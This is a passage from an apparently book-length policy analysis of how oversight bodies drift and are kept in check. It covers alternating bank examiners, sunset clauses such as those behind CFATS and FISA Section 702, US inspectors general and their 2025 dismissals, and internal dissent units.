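Two examiners who alternate can therefore miss more unsound banks than the stricter one would alone. Suppose that state examiners overlook 50% of unsound banks and federal examiners 20%. If they alternate and the latest rating replaces the last, about 35% of unsound banks have too good a rating at a typical moment. If both examine every bank independently and the harsher rating stands, only 10% do. However, using the harsher rating also causes more false alarms. If state examiners wrongly downgrade 5% of sound banks and federal examiners 10%, the share of sound banks with too low a rating is 14.5%, compared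 with 7.5% under alternation.

The examiners' independence matters as much as the rule for combining their ratings. A second examiner who works from the first one's files may overlook the same banks, and the share that both miss could then be as high as 20%.

Agarwal and colleagues used the introduction of the rotation to test this, comparing state banks that had previously faced both supervisors every year with similar national banks and thrifts, from two years before the change to two years after. Once examiners began to alternate, the state banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. Paperwork costs also fell, but supervision became more lenient.

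### Why the state examiners were lenient

Agarwal and colleagues compared states to find out whether state examiners were too lenient or federal ones too strict. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states with more bank failures, and in states whose banks repaid less of the government aid they had received in the financial crisis. Individual banks with a past gap one standard deviation larger were also 40% more likely to fall into severe distress later.

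Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. A collapsing housing market in a state, for example, might cause both bank failures and lenient supervision. The results for individual banks are more persuasive because they account for each bank's earlier ratings and for examiners disagreeing more about some banks than others.

The local economy explained more of the state supervisors' leniency than any other factor tested. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between the examiners grew by about half. State supervisors probably wanted to protect local jobs and lending, so they were most forgiving when banks were most likely to be in danger. This could happen without any pressure from bankers.

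States also rated banks more like the federal agencies did when they spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made a measurable difference. A state that hired more examiners without training them might therefore gain little.

State examiners were also more lenient towards larger banks. Since larger banks pay higher fees, this fits the concern that examiners may go easy on payers who can leave. But larger banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

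### What stricter supervision did in the 2008 crisis

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used the same rotation in a working paper, *Supervising Failing Banks*, and found that supervisors' strictness had large effects on what happened to weak banks. Some banks happened to be due for a federal examination early in the 2008 crisis. Overstretched supervisors then concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so an early strict examination led to closer scrutiny for the rest of the crisis.

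Banks under this stricter supervision recognised more losses and paid out less in dividends. Their chance of failing rose by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.4%. Supervisors closed failing banks about a year sooner, and these failures cost the deposit insurance fund less. On average, a failed bank cost the fund 23 cents for every dollar of its assets.

This seems to contradict the finding that lenient states had more failures. But supervisors usually decide when an insolvent bank closes, so the number of failures partly reflects their behaviour. A strict supervisor closes more banks during a crisis, while years of leniency may leave more banks so weak that they eventually have to close. The cost of each failure is a better test, and by that measure strictness helped.

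However, the strictly supervised banks also lent less in every category, including business loans with relatively low default rates, and cut staff and branches. A supervisor who tolerates a weak bank for a while may help sound businesses keep borrowing in a recession. Correia and colleagues therefore accept that some temporary leniency can be justified, but their results do not establish how much.

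They also found that supervisors' ratings predicted most failures within the following year. Examiners generally knew which banks were in danger, so a second examiner is more useful for making someone act on a problem than for discovering it. To do this, the second examiner needs authority to intervene when the local supervisor will not.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest "tripwires", rules that let a more distant supervisor step in during hard times and at the largest banks. A tripwire could depend on a published statistic, such as the local unemployment rate, so the stricter supervisor could act without the lenient one first admitting its leniency.

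## Sunset clauses and compulsory renewal

A government that ignores an IAEA review risks only embarrassment. A sunset clause makes a review harder to ignore because the body or power under review ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause has three parts: the end date, a review due before that date, and a default outcome if the legislature does nothing.

### Two defaults

Texas sunset reviews have two different defaults, both of which appear in a bill in the Texas Legislature. The state's Higher Education Coordinating Board ceases to exist on its sunset date unless legislators continue it. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct gets the same kind of review every 12 years but continues to exist whatever legislators do. The bill would postpone both dates from 2025 to 2029, so the legislature can move even a firm deadline. A stricter form of the second default also requires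 legislators to vote on the review's findings, and the body keeps its existing powers until they do.

When a body ends automatically unless renewed, its supporters must get a bill through every stage of the legislature, and an opponent needs to stop it at only one. Opponents would have to pass a bill themselves if the body continued by default.

If a body faces the same independent chance q of lapsing at each renewal, its chance of surviving k renewals is (1 − q)ᵏ. With renewals every five years and a 5% chance of lapsing at each, its chance of surviving fifty years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

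| Renewal every | Chance of surviving 50 years if each renewal fails 1% of the time | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 5 years | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 12 years | 96% | 81% | 66% |
| 25 years | 98% | 90% | 81% |

Even a little hostility can produce a 5% failure rate. If five people or chambers can each block a renewal, and each does so independently 1% of the time, the chance of a lapse is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The formula treats every lapse as permanent, although legislatures can revive what they let expire. It also doesn't distinguish lapses that legislators chose from those that almost nobody wanted.

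### State sunset laws since 1976

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 35 more states followed by 1982. In *Sunset*, Kearney (1990) surveyed these states in 1988 and 1989 and found that the laws had ended some agencies but, more importantly, had led to many changes in what agencies did and how they worked. States had terminated 325 bodies by January 1989, 271 of them by 1982, probably because the easiest targets went first.

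The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) describes a 2001 survey of states. Of the 45 that replied, 32 had tried a sunset process, and half of those had dropped it. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes. Alabama's legislature seems to have scheduled more reviews than it could do properly.

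*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) explains sunset laws as a bargaining tool. Governors often dominate state agencies, and the threat of expiry lets the legislature influence an agency's agenda too. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* argues more generally that temporary laws favour the legislature over the executive and let legislators learn from experience before they commit themselves. A sunset clause for a guardian body therefore strengthens the legislature against the executive. It could help Congress resist a president who neglects an agency's mission, but it would also give Congress another way to make threats like those Levitt described at the SEC.

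Comparisons between states don't measure drift directly. Sobel and Dove (2016), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, found that sunset provisions reduced the level of regulation more effectively than other review procedures. That is a success if a state has too many rules, but a regulator that drifted towards leniency might also end up with fewer rules. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that sunsets bring benefits only when legislators conduct a genuine review and lapse is the default. He argues that the dates otherwise become symbolic.

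Texas has kept its sunset process and publishes a running count of the results. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. After these reviews, the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7% of the number of reviews, and merged or transferred the work of 54 more. The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, and a return of $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. Legislators have adopted 80% of its recommendations since 2001.

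These figures come from the body whose worth they are meant to prove. An older fact sheet from the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission put the return at about $25 per dollar for 1982 to 2013. It explained that the savings were estimated from fiscal notes, which forecast a bill's cost before it passes, so the figures show what officials expected to save. They don't show what the legislature would have cut anyway. They also leave out what the public lost, so closing a useful inspectorate counts as a saving just as closing a useless board does.

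The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants a smaller state government, believes that the sunset process has made government grow. Legislators must pass a sunset bill to keep an agency, so special interests attach their own provisions to it.

### The chemical-security programme that nobody renewed

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required American sites with dangerous chemicals to protect them from terrorists. The programme expired on 28 July 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but two days before the deadline, shortly before the Senate's recess, an objection stopped senators from considering the bill.

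Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced* reports that the objection came from a single senator, Rand Paul. He argued that the rules favoured large companies, which could afford compliance staff, and repeated what other agencies already did. In 2021 Congress's audit office did find some duplicate requirements in six of the eight other programmes it compared with this one, though it also found sites that the law left out. A review could have dealt with both problems, but the lapse removed the useful requirements along with the duplicates.

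The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, lost the power to inspect 3,200 high-risk sites or enforce their security plans. It had carried out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third of them had found security gaps, according to HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*. Three years at that rate would be about 5,800 inspections. Companies could also no longer have CISA check staff against the federal terrorist watchlist, which it had been doing for about 9,000 names a month.

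Four months into the lapse, CISA estimated that 36,000 people had gained or sought access to dangerous chemicals without this check, and that it would probably have identified a terrorist among them. The second estimate looks high. The checks had found just over ten people with possible terrorist ties in the vetting scheme's whole history. If ten such matches had occurred over five years, the chance of at least one in any four months would be about 50%. The number of missed inspections is firmer evidence, though it measures the guardian's activity rather than the harm that followed.

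Security experts expected Congress to restore the programme that autumn. About three years later it was still lapsed, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. In September 2026 Congress's audit office, the GAO, was still reporting on the lack of federal terrorist vetting. CISA offers voluntary help, but companies can refuse it. A bill to revive the programme could face the same objections as the renewal did, and no deadline forces senators to deal with it.

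### Section 702 and the price of renewal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who are in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search these messages. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, so critics have been able to demand safeguards at each renewal.

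Renewal has brought some reforms to Section 702, the US foreign surveillance law. Since the 2024 renewal, FBI analysts have needed approval and a written justification to search for an American's messages, and have had to keep records. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of searches complied with the rules in the year to April 2025, but could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

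In March 2026 the court that oversees the programme objected to search filters that let analysts avoid these safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but it had published neither by late October, when it was asking Congress for a renewal. The quality of a sunset review depends on the information legislators receive, and in this case the agencies under review held much of it.

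Attempts to renew the surveillance powers in 2026 failed repeatedly. In April the House rejected extensions of five years and 18 months. Congress then settled for a stopgap of less than two weeks (Los Angeles Times, *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30*, 2026). The House later passed a three-year renewal with more safeguards, including criminal penalties for deliberate violations and a requirement that FBI lawyers approve the bureau's searches. The bill would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

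Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* reports that negotiators were close to another three-year deal when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, as acting intelligence director. Democrats refused to renew the spying power while he was due to oversee it. A last short extension failed in the House, and the law lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

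*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that surveillance continued despite the lapse because the court approves collection for a year at a time and the law lets each approval run its full term. The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Jay Clayton, who became intelligence director in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case internet companies stopped cooperating.

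Supporters of Section 702 in both parties want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has warned officials that a renewal early in 2027 would produce "a very different 702". *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes one plan to include the renewal in the annual defence bill. Reform groups object that legislators would then have no separate vote on requiring a warrant. Trump has made his support conditional on an unrelated elections bill.

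By early December nothing was settled. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some senior legislators feared the defence bill itself might fail because of disputes over its cost and the war with Iran.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Several governments had been unwilling to accept the treaty permanently, so it required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

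The nuclear states wanted an indefinite extension. Many non-nuclear states thought disarmament had been too slow, and some favoured rolling 25-year periods, which would have let them review the bargain again. In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package. The non-nuclear states obtained a stronger review process, with preparatory meetings before each five-yearly conference, and a set of principles on disarmament. These included a target of 1996 for a treaty banning nuclear tests and a call for talks on banning the production of material for weapons. Arab states obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

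Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Negotiations on weapons material have made no progress, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without agreement on a substantive final document. After 1995 the non-nuclear states could still complain at these conferences or withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they could no longer make its continuation depend on progress.

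That leverage was weaker than it sounds, because the treaty also stops a non-nuclear state's neighbours from building weapons. Letting it expire would have endangered the countries that threatened to do so. A 25-year renewal might have forced another round of promises in 2020 without making the nuclear states more likely to keep them.

### Attention and vetoes

Renewal forces legislators to return to a subject they might otherwise forget, which is the main reason to use it for a body that guards against rare disasters. But legislators do not necessarily focus on the body's mission when they return to it. Section 702's renewal became partly a dispute about an appointment and an elections bill. In the five-yearly renewal of drug user fees, companies bargained over speed. The chemical programme had overwhelming support in the House, but its fate still depended on one senator's objections.

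A veto also becomes more valuable with repeated use. Paul now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will not accept a long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information unless the renewal includes a provision on speech.

Sometimes founders can create a guardian body only if they accept a sunset clause. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with such clauses are more likely to pass. Founders may sensibly prefer a body with a 60% chance of lasting fifty years to having none.

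If designers have a choice, they should set the default according to who would suffer from an accidental lapse. People gain some protection when a surveillance power that might be used against them expires, but the public loses protection when an inspectorate expires, and the firms it oversees may gain. A guardian body should therefore usually continue by default, with a compulsory outside review and a guaranteed vote. Quandt's findings, however, give reason to doubt that legislators would take such a review seriously without the threat of a lapse.

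One compromise is to let only some powers expire. Inspections and safety limits could continue indefinitely, while the body's power to grant exemptions would end unless the legislature renewed it. Firms that wanted exemptions would then have a reason to support renewal, because the rules would become stricter if the legislature deadlocked. They could still bargain over the terms of renewal, as drug companies did, but they could not stop the inspections by blocking a bill.

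## Inspectors general

Congress gets some of its information about the FBI's searches under Section 702 from the Justice Department's inspector general, who works inside the department that runs the FBI. An inspector general has a permanent staff and a legal right to the agency's records, and can begin a review without an invitation. The reviewers who went to Japan in 2007 needed an invitation and had six days.

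### The model of 1978

Congress set up the first civilian inspector general's office in 1976 to deal with fraud and waste in federal health programmes, according to Wikipedia's *Office of Inspector General (United States)*. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the idea across the government. CBPP's *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* counts more than 70 federal inspectors general today. The president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's consent, and by law must choose them only for their integrity and demonstrated ability. Most of the others have the same duties, as Lawfare explains, but their agency's head appoints them and can dismiss them.

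Inspectors general conduct audits and investigations. An audit examines whether a programme follows the law and achieves what Congress funded it to achieve. Investigations look into individuals, often after a tip to a hotline. No agency official may stop an inspector general from opening an inquiry or issuing a subpoena, except at a few departments on narrow grounds such as national security.

Every six months the inspector general sends a report to the agency's head, who has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may not edit it. The agency must give a formal decision on each audit finding, but it can reject the recommendation, because an inspector general has no power to order changes. This limit makes sense because an inspector who could direct a programme would later have to audit the results of their own orders.

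### The surveillance of a campaign adviser

In October 2016 the FBI asked the surveillance court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. It renewed the request three times in 2017. Republicans alleged that the bureau had misled the court. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, opened a review in March 2018 after requests from the attorney general and members of Congress. His staff read more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people.

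Horowitz reported in December 2019 that the four applications contained 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had once been an approved contact of another American agency, and an FBI lawyer had altered an email on that point. But Horowitz also found that the FBI had adequate grounds to open the wider investigation, and found no evidence that political bias had led to that decision.

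The inspector general made nine recommendations but couldn't enforce them. But the surveillance court could refuse future applications, and within days it ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent a repeat. The FBI announced more than 40 changes to its procedures. The Justice Department conceded that at least two of the four surveillance applications had lacked a sufficient basis, and the FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty.

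Horowitz then checked whether Page's case was unusual. FBI rules require a file of documents supporting every fact in an application, so his staff asked for the files behind 29 applications concerning other people. The bureau could not find four of the files, and the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The department reviewed the same 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court, but considered only four of them material. Poor record-keeping was therefore widespread. Omissions as serious as those in Page's case may have been rare, but that conclusion relies on the department's judgment of its own mistakes.

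*Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in the presidential power newsletter Executive Functions, lists this review among those that made inspectors general important to executive accountability. The inspector general supplied the facts, but much of the pressure to act on them came from the court and Congress.

### What savings, acceptance rates and report counts measure

Inspectors general usually demonstrate their value by the money they could save. For fiscal 2025 they identified nearly $66 billion in potential savings, according to National Law Review's *Strengthening Accountability* (2026), though agencies still have to act to realize them. These savings have little to do with drift. Horowitz's review of the Page applications, for example, saved almost nothing. A guardian body that drifts towards leniency often spends less than it should, so correcting the drift can increase spending.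 An inspector general who finds that a safety regulator visits too few sites will recommend hiring more inspectors, which costs money.

Judging inspectors general by the share of their recommendations that agencies accept rewards caution. If an agency accepts an inspector's eight recommendations about paperwork but rejects two about its leniency towards industry, the acceptance rate is 80%. The inspector can raise it to 100% the following year by leaving out the two difficult recommendations. Agencies can also accept a recommendation and never carry it out.

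A count of reports gives the Page review the same weight as an audit of one office's travel claims. Arrests and convictions are closer to real results, but they mostly concern fraud by individuals, and a regulator can be lenient without any of its staff committing a crime.

The check of 29 applications came closer to measuring drift because it compared the agency's decisions with its own rules and evidence. An inspector who checked a random sample this way every few years could show whether the gap between them was growing. Few of the figures that inspectors general publish are based on this kind of comparison.

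### What vacancies reveal

A vacancy is in principle a natural test of what an inspector general contributes, because only the person in charge changes. But there is little research, and most of it is opinion.

In 2018 GAO, Congress's audit office, published a survey of inspectors general about acting heads, who fill a vacant post temporarily. Most of the permanent inspectors who replied did not think acting heads were inherently less independent, but a similar majority thought they appeared less independent, especially if they were applying for the permanent job. HSToday reports that 12 of 64 offices had vacancies in September 2017. Four of nine acting inspectors, and about 36% of staff, thought having an acting head harmed morale.

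Danielle Brian, who directed the Project On Government Oversight, testified to the Senate in 2015 that some inspector general offices completed as many audits and investigations under acting heads as under permanent ones. Those offices may still have been less independent under acting heads, because an acting head who avoids difficult subjects can produce the usual number of reports.

*The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General* compared the self-reported output of 54 offices over ten and a half years, and tested whether output changed when party control of Congress or the presidency did. Offices whose inspectors were appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate produced more than those whose inspectors were appointed by the agency head. But the first group includes the offices of the largest departments, so the two groups differ in many other ways. A study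 would be more convincing if it followed the same offices through vacancies and rechecked the agencies' decisions instead of counting reports.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed the inspectors general of 18 agencies, according to Lawfare. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he dismissed 17 inspectors. Among the Cabinet departments, only the inspectors at Justice and Homeland Security kept their posts.

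Congress had tried to prevent such dismissals by amending the law in 2022, after Trump dismissed inspectors in his first term with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. Law & Crime reports that a president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons". This time, the inspectors received a two-sentence email about "changing priorities", and Congress received no notice.

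Eight of the inspectors general Trump fired sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. If she did, he could notify Congress, wait 30 days and lawfully dismiss them again. A plaintiff must show irreparable harm to get a reinstatement order, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm".

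According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Reyes then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided whether Congress could protect members of the FTC from removal. After the Court ruled for the president, she told both sides in July 2026 to prepare for the next stage. The inspectors had also asked for back pay, which is probably the most they can still win.

The 30 days' notice is meant to give legislators time to object to a dismissal. It only helps if they want to object and if a court might undo a dismissal made without notice. Lisa Cook stayed on the Federal Reserve Board during her lawsuit, whereas the inspectors immediately lost access to their offices and devices.

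### The successors

The 2022 law's rule on vacancies has held up better. When a post becomes vacant, the inspector's senior deputy takes over unless the president chooses an existing inspector general or a senior employee of an inspector general's office. Executive Functions found that Trump had largely followed this rule, even while denying that Congress could limit his power to remove officials. More than 55% of presidentially appointed inspector general posts were vacant, according to an analysis by the advocacy group CREW. Career officials run most of the offices with vacancies.

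A president therefore usually needs the Senate's consent to install a loyalist, and the Senate has given it. Executive Functions counts eight confirmed appointees, most of whom have ties to the administration. One of them, T. March Bell at the health department, described his role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump".

NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (August 2026) gives the most detailed account of such an office. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before she became the department's inspector general. She ended the early alerts that her office published about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Draft reports show that she removed sections on how the loss of primary care doctors affected the health system. She told NOTUS that staff concerns about shortages were "hearsay",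 that the alerts had achieved little, and that she alone makes final decisions.

At the Defense Department, the new inspector general stopped his staff's proposal to evaluate military strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become highly political.

Other cases are harder to classify. Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general at Homeland Security, investigated a $220 million advertising campaign by Secretary Kristi Noem and told Congress that her team had obstructed him. Executive Functions suggests he may have succeeded because the White House already wanted her to go. It also credits Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman who became the Labor Department's inspector general, with an aggressive inquiry into that department's secretary. NOTUS later reported that D'Esposito had fired the career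 official who led the investigation into her alleged relationship with a staff member. The labor secretary left office, but D'Esposito had not published a report by August.

Being a career official does not guarantee independence. Brian Harrison, a career employee whom Trump made acting inspector general at the housing department, told staff that Congress meant inspectors to be "the strong right arm of the secretary".

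### The administration's case

Inspectors general work in the executive branch and can issue subpoenas and refer people for prosecution. The administration's lawyers argue that the Constitution lets the president dismiss officials who exercise such power. This argument does not depend on the White House's description of the dismissed inspectors as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (Government Executive, 2025), and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the FTC strengthens it.

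Earlier presidents also removed inspectors general. Ronald Reagan dismissed 16 when he took office in 1981, and The War Horse notes that Barack Obama removed the inspector general of AmeriCorps, the national service agency, in 2009. The Washington Times defended the 2025 dismissals, arguing that misconduct was rampant and that the president wanted people who would do more than produce the required annual reports.

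The argument is persuasive when an agency's staff have grown too close to an industry. A president who wants to correct that has good reason to choose a zealous inspector, and an inspector with his support may get more cooperation. The argument is much weaker when the pressure comes from the president or from a secretary he wants to protect. It also justifies letting presidents choose inspectors more easily than it justifies letting them conceal their reasons for dismissing inspectors, since publishing a reason would not have stopped Trump from replacing anyone.

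### Fewer reports and fewer staff

In the six months to March 2026, the average Cabinet department's inspector general published 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigation reports than in 2020 to 2024. NOTUS reported these figures from *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service. The average office also had 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024.

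| Inspector general's office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% |
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

Staff losses alone could account for most of the average decline. Offices have 19% fewer staff and complete 15% fewer audits, so each employee completes about 5% more audits than before, but about 7% fewer investigative reports. These per-employee figures are rough because the staffing and output data cover different dates. In the three offices with the deepest staff cuts, however, investigative reports fell about twice as fast as staff. According to the Partnership, offices drop investigations first because the law requires them to complete certain audits.

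The effects of dismissing many inspectors on one night are hard to isolate, because a hiring freeze, budget pressure and a 43-day government shutdown followed. Only two Cabinet inspectors kept their posts, leaving little to compare against. The Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general ended an audit of pandemic programmes partly for lack of resources, and that the inspector at AmeriCorps had only two auditors left.

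The evidence of timidity comes mainly from interviews. Staff told NOTUS that acting heads were trying to avoid attention and that colleagues no longer wrote about some problems they found. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and some had lost their jobs or influence. But they described omissions from reports, which can't be found by counting reports.

Agencies have also become less cooperative. Homeland Security delayed or refused its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months, sometimes citing "management preference". The Education Department would not give its inspector general an organisation chart.

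Congress has declined to cut inspector general offices' funding on average since 2024, despite repeated requests from the administration. Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* found that one proposed budget would have cut funding for Cabinet inspectors general by an average of 12% from 2024 levels. The cuts would have been 28% at Interior and Justice, but only 2% at Health and 6% at Defense, where the Senate had recently confirmed Trump's nominees for inspector general. However, the State Department, which had no confirmed inspector general, would have lost just 4%, so the figures are at best suggestive of smaller cuts for offices led by his nominees.

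### Money the joint council already had

Inspectors general share a body called the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. It trains their staff, runs a website that publishes their reports, and investigates complaints against them. Its 74 members cover most of its costs by paying from their own budgets into a fund that does not expire at the end of the year, so the council seemed safe from a yearly budget vote.

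But the White House budget office has to release the money before the council can spend it. In September 2025 that office, under Russell Vought, announced that it would release none. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that inspectors general had become "corrupt" and "partisan" and in some cases had "lied to the public". At least 15 inspectors' websites with whistleblower hotlines went offline, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025).

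Collins and Grassley (2025), two senior Republican senators who had backed the law that created the council, asked Vought to reverse his decision. According to a court complaint published by CREW (2025), the complete stoppage lasted from 1 October to 17 November. The budget office then released $4.3 million to last until 30 January 2026. A later spending schedule on OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund* added $3.1 million and held back $22.1 million of the fund's $29.5 million until the next fiscal year. Three advocacy groups sued in December 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget*, 2025).

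Vought had also refused to request money for the CFPB. In both cases, the funding rule avoided a yearly vote in Congress but left one step to an official who answered to the president.

### Who inspects the inspectors

The council's Integrity Committee, made up mostly of inspectors general, handles complaints against other inspectors general and their senior staff. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) found serious weaknesses. From October 2020 to March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. The committee had dropped the required second check by a lawyer, so a single manager decided which complaints were frivolous.

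The law allows 150 days for an investigation, but the five that GAO examined took between 427 and 1,246 days. The committee relies on other inspectors' offices to investigate, and it struggled to find offices that would help and treat the work as a priority. Those offices failed to send 37 of the 90 monthly updates they owed. In four of the five cases, the committee reached different conclusions from the investigators without fully explaining why.

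Five hand-picked cases cannot show how the committee usually performs, but GAO also estimated from a representative sample of opened cases that only 24% met every deadline. Nearly all of this happened before the dismissals, so they did not cause the weakness. As in peer reviews of nuclear regulators, the reviewers have their own jobs to do and may prefer not to judge a colleague. In 2024 the inspectors did recommend that President Biden consider removing Cuffari for misconduct, but Cuffari kept his post.

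GAO made eight recommendations for better procedures, and the council accepted them. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reports that some House Republicans cited GAO's findings in support of abolishing the council. American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) reports that in September a House committee approved the bill to abolish it. The bill would give the White House authority to oversee inspectors general and move some of the council's functions to the budget office that had withheld the council's money.

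### Who should appoint and remove the watchdog

An inspector general can resist pressure from anyone except the person who controls the inspector general's job. Appointment by the agency's head is therefore the weakest arrangement for detecting an agency's drift from its mission, because that drift often involves its leaders.

| Who controls the post | What the watchdog can usually examine | Where it is weakest |
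|---|---|---|
| The agency's head | Misconduct by junior staff | Decisions by the head |
| The president, with Senate consent to appointments | Misconduct up to the agency's head | Matters in which the president has a stake, if the Senate supports him |
| A legislature | Pressure from the executive | Access to records, and matters in which the legislature has a stake |

GAO is the nearest American example of a watchdog that belongs to the legislature, but the president nominates its head, by custom from a list that Congress proposes. In 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy to Russell Vought at the budget office, apparently without such a list, according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*. GAO also has less access than an inspector general inside an agency. One employee told NOTUS that GAO had not started some inquiries because it expected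 agencies to refuse to cooperate.

Where the constitution permits, neither the head of a guardian body nor its main principal should be able to appoint or remove its inspector general acting alone. A legislature could appoint the inspector to a single long term by a two-thirds vote, and dismissal could require the same vote or a court's finding of misconduct. The two-thirds vote prevents one party from installing an ally, but it also lets a minority keep the post empty, so a career deputy should take over automatically when the post is vacant.

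Under American law, Congress probably can no longer stop the president from dismissing inspectors general, but it can still restrict who replaces them. The 2022 rule on vacancies has done more than the rule on notice, because a president gains less from firing an inspector when the deputy takes over. The deputy may still be timid, but Steven Stebbins, a career official who was acting inspector general at the Defense Department, completed a very critical report on Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal. Executive Functions attributes this partly to a formal request from both parties' leaders on the Senate's armed services committee, which made the inquiry harder to stop. Congress could give the minority party's committee leaders the right to make such a request on their own, so that an acting inspector would not have to wait for the president's party to agree.

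## Internal units paid to disagree

An adversarial unit challenges an agency's conclusions while the agency can still change them, or tests its defences before a real enemy does, whereas an inspector general usually examines a decision after the agency has made it. Some adversarial units have correctly identified serious dangers that their employers then did nothing about, so it matters who hears an objection and whether anyone has to answer it.

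### Four ways to organise dissent

An assigned devil's advocate argues against a conclusion, whether or not they believe the argument. A red team tests the body's defences by trying to get past them. A technical authority is an engineer or office whose approval a project needs before it can depart from a safety requirement. Protected dissent lets ordinary staff object on their own account and forbids managers to punish them for it.

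| Form | Who usually hears the objection | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned devil's advocate | The body's head, and the staff who reached the conclusion | Usually not |
| Testing team | The managers of the defences, and sometimes an outside overseer | Only if a rule requires a correction and a new test |
| Technical authority | The project's manager, then more senior managers | Yes, because the project must wait until it gets approval or someone senior overrules the objection |
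| Protected dissent | A designated senior official | Often, but a reply is enough |

In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the US State Department created the Dissent Channel, a protected way for diplomats to send objections to the secretary of state's planning staff, who must reply. In July 2021, 23 employees of the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to ask for a faster evacuation. Kabul fell a month later with the evacuation far from complete. American nuclear regulatory staff also have a formal dissent procedure, and members of many central bank committees can vote against their colleagues.

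### Assigned and sincere dissent in the laboratory

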